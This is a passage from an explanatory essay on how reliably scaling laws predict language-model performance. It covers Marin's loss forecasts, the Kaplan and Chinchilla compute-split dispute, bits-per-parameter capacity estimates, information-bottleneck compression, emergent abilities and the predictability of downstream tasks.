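| 10^23 | 2.03 | 1.11 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| 10^25 | 1.91 | 1.26 | 3.6 | about 190 |

The same percentage error corresponds to a larger factor at larger scales because less of the loss remains above the floor. The factor also depends on the value used for the floor, though not by much at 10^23, where the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give 1.6 for a 1% error instead of 1.7.

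Measured losses give factors of similar size. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) lists losses on private code of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte for four models trained with roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. A 1% reduction in loss took about 1.3 times the compute between the second and third models, and about 1.8 times between the third and fourth. On mathematics problems, where the loss was still falling faster, the factor between the third and fourth models was only 1.3. Magic uses the same kind of conversion to claim that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute, so that figure is also sensitive to small errors in the loss.

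If Delphi's curve resembles the refitted Chinchilla one, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about 11% in compute. This figure is rough because the text and tokens differ. For the 129-billion-parameter model, a 1% error would correspond to about 70% in compute. Hall credits that model's recipe with a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over Delphi's, which by the same conversion is equivalent to reducing the loss by about 3%. A 1% forecast error is therefore about a third as large as the new recipe's theoretical improvement.

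### Comparison with a naive forecast

A forecast deserves credit only for how much more accurate it is than a simple guess. One such guess is that the large run will have the same loss as the largest small run. Another comes from drawing a straight line through the smallest and largest of the small runs on logarithmic axes and extending it to the large run, assuming the loss has no floor.

Under the refitted Chinchilla equation, the loss falls from 2.41 to 2.03 over Delphi's range. The guess of no change is therefore 19% too high, and the straight line gives 1.72, which is 15% too low and below the floor. Marin's forecast was off by 0.2%, more than seventy times less than either guess. That accuracy required a good estimate of how quickly the curve flattens, so it is strong evidence that the team had one. The same accuracy would be weaker evidence over a shorter range. For a run only ten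 times larger than the last, the guess of no change would be 5% too high, and a straight line through the last two budgets would be off by just 2%.

Magic's losses on code show that a fitted curve can predict worse than assuming no change. A power law with a floor, drawn through the losses of the first three models, predicts 0.185 for the fourth, which is 4.5% too low. Assuming no change from the third model gives 0.202, which is 4.1% too high. The budgets are rounded and Magic may have changed something else in the largest run, so this doesn't refute power laws. But a forecast "within 5%" of that run would not have been evidence for the curve, because assuming no change was also that accurate.

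### Why beating a forecast is an error

Marin's mixture-of-experts model ended with a lower loss than the team's registered prediction. Although this was a good result for the model, it was still an error in the formula. The formula's floor might have been too high or its exponent too small. The interaction between model size and data that Videau and colleagues found could also explain the error.

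If people praise a team for beating its forecasts, the team has a reason to register pessimistic ones. The run would have beaten a registered loss of 2.5 by a wide margin, but that forecast would have been useless for planning. Scoring forecasts by their distance from the result, in either direction, removes that incentive. It also makes sense for anyone who uses forecasts to prepare for a model's abilities, because underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

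The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model is hard to score in this way. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, and they did change the mixture of training data partway through. A better score than predicted could therefore come from the changes or from an error in the formula, so only a worse score would count clearly against the forecast. It would be cleaner to test each change on small models and register a revised forecast before applying the change to the large one.

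Changing the training data can also lower the loss without improving the model. Dial notes that Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict, so its training loss can't be compared directly with that of the 129-billion-parameter model. A target such as Paloma avoids this problem because the test text stays the same.

### How far a success extends

Delphi's success shows that one recipe, for ordinary compute-optimal models trained on mostly English web text, scaled predictably from 3 × 10^20 to 10^23 operations. The formula could be wrong even for that recipe, since errors in the floor and the exponent can cancel out at the target. The result is also little evidence about trends across models released over the years, whose recipes all differ.

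Small changes to a training recipe can make training unstable. To prepare for the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial's team tested a small model with a particular optimizer for its embedding table. At the planned learning rate, the largest spike in the table's gradient was about 6 times the median. It was about 60 times the median when the rate was 20% higher, and about 700 times when it was 40% higher. In another test, leaving out a small penalty on the model's raw output scores made the loss diverge, but only when the model trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, so a scaling law fitted to shorter runs would not have predicted it.

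Marin's record is also not a random sample of training runs. Dial writes that a registered forecast means something only if the team works on the forecast and launches a design it trusts to scale predictably. For the largest run, the team was reluctant to depart from the designs of the two earlier runs because it would have lost the evidence that those designs were stable. This is sensible engineering, but it means the successes show only that predictability is achievable, not how often a recipe chosen without regard to predictability would scale smoothly. Publishing forecasts in advance at least lets outsiders count a team's failures.

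### Tasks that worsened with size and then recovered

A correct loss forecast doesn't guarantee that a model will improve at any particular task. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest run by Ian McKenzie and colleagues in 2022 and 2023, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The organisers selected eleven. One of these, hindsight neglect, asked whether a person had been right to take a bet, given the odds. In all the worked examples in the prompt, the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost, so a model could learn to judge a bet only by its outcome. It then gave the wrong answer when a good bet had lost, and larger models made this mistake more often.

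Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the eleven tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and improved throughout on the last. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. Extrapolating from the contest's results would have predicted the wrong direction for most of the tasks.

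Loss forecasts can be accurate despite these reversals because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If the loss doubled on one token in a thousand, the average would rise by about 0.1%, which is half of Delphi's forecast error. To predict performance on a task, researchers must also fit a relation between loss and score, as in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), and that relation can change direction too.

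Wei and colleagues suggested that each of these tasks contains an easier, misleading one, such as judging a bet by its outcome. They proposed that the smallest models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and only the largest ignore it. If they are right, most of the models in the contest were too small to show the recovery. A better formula would probably not have helped, because Caballero and colleagues found a limit on predicting bends far from the fitted points.

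## Repeated studies that changed the constants

A formula can predict results well for one training recipe and still contain constants that another team would not reproduce. The best-known example is how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Two influential papers, published two years apart, gave different answers.

### Two answers

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with a thousand times the compute should train a model about 155 times larger on about 6.5 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents near 0.5, so the same increase in compute should make model size and the number of tokens each grow about 32-fold.

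Developers followed the first answer and then the second. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher had 1.1 tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had 0.5. Chinchilla had 20 and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Meta later trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

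Chinchilla's results showed which advice was better, but not why the measurements had differed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, slowly lowering the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens. A loss recorded early in such a run is higher than the final loss of a run designed to end at that point, so short training looks worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent.

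### Counting the embedding table

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding parameters out of both model size and compute. This hardly matters for a large model, but a small one consists mostly of embeddings. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the designs of the Chinchilla models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

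Here N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings. A model with N = 100,000 has 2.3 million parameters in total, one with 10 million has 20 million, and one with a billion has 1.05 billion. Between the first two, N grows a hundredfold but the whole model grows ninefold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow much faster than it does.

To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to simulate training curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, then analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues. When all parameters are counted, the same equations give 0.46 and 0.51.

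Without embeddings, the relation's exponent changes with N, so the relation is not a power law. With the corrected constants, Pearce and Song's formula gives a local exponent of 0.76 at N = 1,000, 0.98 at 2 million and 0.54 at a billion. A single exponent of about 0.75 averages over these changes and is wrong at the sizes that developers care about.

Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they left them out. Changing the schedule had much less effect. Three schedules gave exponents of 0.46 to 0.49, as long as each model had a well-chosen learning rate. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same contrast in networks with only two layers. With embeddings, model size and data grew at nearly equal rates, and without them the exponent for size was 0.742. This only partly agrees with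 the 2020 paper, because their exponent for data was 0.386 instead of the paper's 0.27.

### Retracing the 2020 experiment

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the original study and corrected it one step at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. Kaplan and colleagues had reported an exponent of 0.88 from their runs and 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text a network processes between updates of its parameters. The repeat study started from the uncorrected 0.88.

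| Setup | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

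The output layer scores every possible next token by multiplying the network's final list of numbers by a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In many networks this is the same table as the input embeddings. Looking up a row at the input takes almost no compute, but the multiplication at the output takes a substantial amount. Leaving it out understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Porian and colleagues therefore identified much the same omission as Pearce and Song.

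Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues always used 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The ideal training length for the smallest models was shorter than this, so they had to process extra text to get through the warmup. This raised the best number of tokens at small compute budgets, so that number seemed to grow slowly as the budget increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

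The batch size caused a similar problem. At about half a million tokens per step, small models reached their compute limit after only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate, and how long the optimizer averages past gradients separately for each model size.

On RefinedWeb, the exponent fell by 0.338. Counting the output layer accounts for 0.129 of this, the shorter warmup for 0.104, and tuning for 0.105 when measured from the setup without matched decay. Each correction contributed about a third of the drop, though making them in another order might change the shares. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved the exponent by only 0.03 and wasn't needed, since the final setup keeps the learning rate constant after warmup. Decay lowers the loss for both large and small models, and more so at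 larger budgets, but it barely affects the best split of compute between model size and data.

Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to parameter counting than Porian and colleagues do. This is partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which already includes a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and left the output layer out of the parameter count, they got 0.717. The effect of counting also depends on the model sizes studied. Pearce and Song simulated models with as few as 790 non-embedding parameters, and at that size the count leaves out nearly the whole model.

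The original errors were hard to notice because two of them cancelled in the most prominent graph, which plots best loss against compute. Long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small models, while omitting the output layer from the count understated their compute. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the curve was almost the same before any correction as after all of them, so checking it alone would not have revealed a problem with the recommended split.

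The corrected result could itself be biased, because Porian and colleagues tuned their small models on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour that ratio. They examined this and expect the effect to be small. Their main experiments also stopped at compute budgets more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, but the best model size they extrapolated for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of its actual size.

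### Where the number twenty comes from

The rule of twenty tokens per parameter comes from a table in which Hoffmann and colleagues list the best number of training tokens for models of different sizes. The ratio is 20.0 for 400 million parameters and 21.6 for 10 trillion. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend 4.2 trillion tokens for a model with 175 billion parameters, a ratio of 24.

The ratio is much more sensitive to details than the exponents are. If the two exponents of the Chinchilla equation are equal, the best ratio is

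D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

With α near one third, the best ratio of data to model size is roughly the cube of B/A. If a different text collection raises B by 10%, the ratio rises by 33%, but the rule that size and data grow together doesn't change. Counting text in characters instead of tokens would multiply the ratio by about four without changing the exponents.

Czech and colleagues collected exponents that other teams had published. The table lists some of them, along with the change in the best ratio that each pair implies for a thousandfold increase in compute.

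| Model and data | Year | Exponent for size | Exponent for data | Change in tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, web text | 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | divided by 24 |
| DeepSeek, early dataset | 2024 | 0.450 | 0.550 | times 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, later dataset | 2024 | 0.524 | 0.476 | divided by 1.4 |
| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 2024 | 0.578 | 0.422 | divided by 2.9 |
| Llama 3, web text | 2024 | 0.463 | 0.537 | times 1.7 |
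| OLMo, web text | 2025 | 0.458 | 0.542 | times 1.8 |
| Diffusion language model, web text | 2025 | 0.589 | 0.411 | divided by 3.4 |
| Multimodal model, language | 2026 | 0.47 | 0.53 | times 1.5 |
| Multimodal model, vision | 2026 | 0.37 | 0.63 | times 6.0 |
| Sparse multimodal model | 2025 | 0.361 | 0.656 | times 7.7 |
| Protein model that fills in gaps | 2024 | 0.776 | 0.230 | divided by 43 |

For ordinary language models, the later exponents for model size lie between 0.45 and 0.58, well below 0.73. At any of these values, the best ratio of data to model size changes by no more than about a factor of three over a thousandfold range of compute. Near-equal growth of model size and data is therefore a stable approximation for text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the original guidance still holds when the analysis is deliberately changed.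 But the rule does not carry over to images, proteins or sparse multimodal models, where the exponents can be much higher or lower.

Some of the variation between language models is unexplained. DeepSeek's researchers attributed the 0.578 they got on OpenWebText2 to its higher-quality text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, because the collection is small. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found that the best ratio of text to parameters was far higher than Chinchilla's, and credited improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues used most of those improvements and still got a ratio close to Chinchilla's. Differences in how studies count parameters may also contribute, since Pearce and Song list DeepSeek and MiniCPM among the studies that leave out embeddings.

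Changes to the training recipe can also shift the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues tried maximal update parameterization, a way of scaling initial values and learning rates with the network's width. The exponents became 0.42 for size and 0.58 for data, so the best ratio of data to model size would triple if compute grew a thousandfold. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from networks with two and four layers.

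In a sparse model, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model was trained on 34 tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted, or 780 if only those active for any given token are. Comparing either number with twenty tokens per parameter would be meaningless without a new measurement for sparse models.

Even a carefully measured ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain at the largest budgets. For Llama 3, the 60% gap in tokens between the parabolas and the direct fit becomes a factor of 2.6 in the ratio, because on a fixed budget more tokens mean a smaller model. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size begin to fall below the trend at their highest budgets, which would mean that larger models need more than twenty tokens per parameter. Twenty is a reasonable first guess for a dense text model with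 an ordinary recipe, but an error of a factor of two or three would not be surprising.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers have also proposed a constant for how much information a network can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated it at 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated it at about 3.6.

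Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people, giving each a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These choices carry 47.6 bits per person, the base-two logarithm of the number of combinations. For a million people, the names add about 7 bits each, so the whole set holds about 55 million bits. After training networks on the biographies, they used each network's loss on the names and attributes to calculate the fewest bits it would need to predict them that well, then divided by its number of parameters. Networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at 2 bits per parameter or slightly above, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the million biographies takes about 27 million parameters.

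The capacity of 2 bits per parameter holds when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it falls to 1. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits made no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7. Capacity for useful facts fell most, by a factor of 20, when seven eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Adding a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

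Morris and colleagues trained networks on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The strings contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Morris and colleagues measured this memorization by subtracting the network's total loss over the dataset, in bits, from the dataset's total information. They then enlarged the dataset until the amount memorized stopped rising, and took the maximum as the network's capacity.

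Capacity grew in proportion to size, at 3.64 bits per parameter, across networks of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. With 16-bit arithmetic, individual designs averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Training with 32-bit arithmetic raised the average to only 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each parameter added no capacity.

### Whether these are the same quantity

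*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes 3.6 bits per parameter as a refinement of the earlier 2 and combines them into a range of 2 to 4. But the two experiments measure different things. Morris and colleagues, who found 3.6, count every bit in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2, count only the facts, although their networks also have to learn English sentences and find the right fact when given a name. Their ratio fell slightly when each person had one fixed biography instead of many wordings, and they attribute the drop to capacity wasted on sentence structure.

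Wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the attributes with random codes in a fixed sentence pattern, and the peak was again about 2. The need to look facts up by name may explain more, but neither paper ran the obvious test of training the same network on both kinds of data. Both figures are also lower bounds on what a network could store, because a different training method might let it store more.

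Training time affects both. In the random-string experiment, every network trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings, so with a dataset of 8 million strings it trained on each one only about 256 times. After that training, the network that Morris and colleagues examined in detail had stored little more than half of its usual maximum. They expect that more training would have brought it closer to the maximum.

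Capacity per parameter depends on which parameters are counted, as the compute split did. The smallest network in the random-string experiment had 80,400 parameters, of which about 65,500 were token embeddings. Its capacity with 32-bit arithmetic was 4.2 bits per parameter. Excluding the embeddings from the count would have made it 23 bits per parameter.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later reported a much lower figure, using the method of Morris and colleagues but with small transformers memorising random labels. Capacity was again nearly proportional to size, at 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 when the fitted line was forced through zero. The smallest network stored only about 4,900 bits, so these networks were far smaller than those in the other studies, and the lower figure may reflect their size as well as the different task.

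Work from the 1960s to the 1980s showed that a perceptron, a network with a single layer, can store up to 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is the same, but the perceptron result does not predict that figure for biographies in a network with many layers. The theory concerns random labels, and the experiment closest to that setting gave 0.78.

All three experiments support capacity growing in proportion to size, and Morris and colleagues tested this on larger networks. They fitted a formula, based on capacity divided by dataset size, for how well an outsider can tell from the loss whether a text was in the training data. They then trained networks with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets chosen to give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. Four of the six results were within 0.03 of the prediction, and the two aimed at 0.75 were too low by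 0.04 and 0.09. This is good evidence for proportionality but no evidence for the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. The formula has free constants that multiply and shift the capacity term, so it would have fitted equally well with 2 bits per parameter.

The exact number of bits per parameter matters when estimating a model's size from how much it knows, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* does for closed models. A model that has stored a trillion bits of facts would need about 280 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, 500 billion at 2 bits, and a trillion if most of those facts appeared only about 100 times in training. Such estimates should therefore be calibrated on similar facts in models of known size, rather than rely on a universal constant.

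## Changes of metric and measuring method

Leaving out the embedding parameters moved a scaling exponent from about 0.5 to 0.74. A change in how researchers measure a network can also make a pattern appear or vanish. This has happened with the well-known claims that networks compress their inputs late in training and that large language models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack.

### Compression late in training

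Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, which took a few hundred passes through the data in their experiments, each layer gains information about the correct answer. In the compression phase, which took thousands of passes, the layers lose information about the input. The idea comes from information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps what is relevant to the answer and discards the rest. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that the random noise of training on small batches causes the compression, and that compression is largely why deep networks don't overfit.

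They measured mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. For an input X and the activity T of a layer, it is

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

where H is entropy. In an ordinary network the input completely determines the activity, so H(T|X) is zero and the information equals H(T), the entropy of the layer's activity.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had 12 binary inputs, and so 4,096 possible input patterns. If each pattern produces even slightly different activity throughout training, H(T) stays at 12 bits, its highest possible value. To get a number that could change, they divided each neuron's range of −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treated all activity within a bin as identical, although the network itself does no such rounding.

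Their neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that saturates (levels off) at −1 and 1. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018) used a single neuron to show how binning and saturation together can produce compression. The neuron multiplies its input, a random number drawn from a standard bell curve, by a weight. The table gives the binned information for four weights.

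| Weight | Share of inputs in the two outermost bins | Binned information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

With a small weight, all the activity falls in a few bins near zero. As the weight grows, the activity spreads over all 30 bins and then piles up in the outermost two, where little more than the sign of the input can be recovered. Weights in these networks start small and grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls, even though the neuron still responds differently to every input.

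Most modern networks use activation functions other than tanh, such as ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit at which to saturate. When Saxe and colleagues ran the original code with ReLU in place of tanh, every ReLU layer's information about the input rose throughout training.

In their other experiments, tanh networks compressed about as much when each training step used the whole dataset, which removes the batch noise proposed as the cause of compression. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed without generalising well. Saxe and colleagues did find that hidden layers lose information about parts of the input irrelevant to the task, but during fitting rather than in a later phase.

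### The replies and an exact measurement

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded while the critical paper was still under public review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, the two accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found compression.

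Of 21 later studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Schwartz-Ziv himself, with Alemi, wrote one of the six that found none, which studied ensembles of infinitely wide networks. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this work, reports that some ReLU networks compressed from some random starting states, but not on average. These networks did compress under weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, possibly because it leaves many neurons inactive.

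Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by training networks whose neurons could take only a limited number of values. They rounded each neuron's activity during training, before it passed to the next layer, so the rounding was part of the network and they could calculate the information exactly. When they repeated the original experiment this way, every layer had a fitting phase and the output layer also had a compression phase. With tanh, only the last hidden layer compressed, and with ReLU, none of the hidden layers did. Larger networks, with many neurons in each layer, lost no information even when the rounding was coarse.

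The original observation was therefore more than an artefact of binning, but whether compression occurs during training depends on the activation function, the width of the layers and the precision of the arithmetic. The claim that compression explains generalisation still fails under the exact measurements, because some networks generalise without compressing.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

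Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but PaLM succeeded at 540 billion. If abilities really arrive this way, researchers cannot predict them by testing small models.

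Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring usually produces the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

The table applies this to models whose loss on the answer halves with every tenfold increase in size. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss).

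| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 million | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 million | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row to the last, but the share of correct answers barely changes between the two smallest models and then rises steeply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero about 97% of the time, so it would seem to lack the ability.

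This explains why the jump in the GPT models' arithmetic disappeared under a count of wrong tokens. With enough test questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found above-chance accuracy even in the smallest GPT-3 model. They also examined published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

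### What the metric doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where models don't have to get a long answer entirely right.

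Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those cases to the threshold in multiple-choice scoring. Zhao gives the simplest version, in which an underlying score rises with the logarithm of model size and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold. This produces a perfect step for one question. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and if they differ in difficulty, models pass their thresholds at different sizes and the average rises gradually. A sharp jump in the average therefore requires models to pass the thresholds for many questions at about the same size, which the metric doesn't explain.

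The p^10 calculation also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. A model that learns to carry digits, for example, could start getting several digits right at once. The calculation also takes the smooth rise in p as given, so forecasting exact-match accuracy would still require predicting p on that particular task.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since a metric used for most tasks would also account for most of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also searched for jumps with a formula that divides the total change in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that they counted a case as emergent only if this ratio was above 100, a threshold so strict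 that few cases could qualify.

For some purposes, the stricter metric is the right one. A computer command with one wrong token usually fails, so a user would notice the difference between a model that gets 2% of commands right and one that gets 37% right, however smoothly the probabilities changed. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the claim that such a change is unpredictable.

By 2026, neither side's original position had fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in a network's internal representations during a single training run. Lourie and colleagues likewise write in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments that well-chosen metrics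 reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. A jump that persists when the metric, prompt and selection of questions change is better evidence of a change in the model, and Zhao recommends checking for this. However, many published claims rest on one metric and a few model sizes.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Sudden jumps are only one way for a forecast to fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted task score against model loss for 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, then sorted the plots by eye. They judged that 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula. Of the rest, nine had no trend, seven were noisy, six rose and fell, four got worse as the loss improved (inverse scaling), and only two had a sudden breakthrough.

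The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama, a collection of web text, scored better than models trained on C4, another such collection, when both had equal loss on C4 text, but worse when both had equal loss on computer code. Results also varied between laboratories. Three of the ten tasks that a second group had also used showed a different kind of trend in that group's results. Scores on one, a test of common sense, rose and fell in the first group's results but followed a clean curve in the second's. Another task seemed to have no trend in the second group's results, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

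The figure of 39% depends on visual judgement, since Lourie and colleagues gave no numerical criterion for a predictable task. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, had the language model GPT-o3 label the same 46 plots. A strict prompt gave 3 predictable tasks. A prompt closer to the published definition gave 23, and another such prompt, run twice, gave 24 and 30. Robertson recommends replacing visual judgement with a rule, such as a minimum R² for a stated formula.

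Robertson's title mentions humans, but no new people labelled the plots, so his results may partly reflect one model's difficulty in reading graphs. His runs with the looser prompts also counted both breakthroughs as predictable. A breakthrough can follow a smooth S-curve once the whole curve is visible, but that is little help to someone who has seen only the flat part. Still, his full table supports a more robust result than the 39%. All five sets of labels, including the original, rejected the same 16 tasks, and the four sets other than the strict prompt's agreed that 14 tasks were predictable. The label for each of the remaining 16 tasks varies between sets.

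### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, give a more optimistic account. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fit accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The ten-token example would produce a formula of this kind, because −ln(p^10) is ten times the loss per token. If that loss is a power law in compute, so is −ln Q. But they chose the formula because it fits, and say they have no mechanism to explain it.

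They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The formula's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law. Its largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the formula's average error was 1.5 points. The common two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, had an average error of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used in the second stage. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that the second stage amplifies.

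These results conflict less with those of Lourie and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Six of the twelve benchmarks are also among the 46 tasks, and Lourie and colleagues had already labelled five of them as predictable. The forecasts also cover a much shorter range than Marin's forecast for Delphi, which extended to 300 times the compute. Most importantly, Krajewski and colleagues excluded from the fit any run whose accuracy was less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their formula can therefore predict how an ability grows once it is visible, but it hasn't been shown to predict when an ability will first appear. They say that reliable forecasts begin only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

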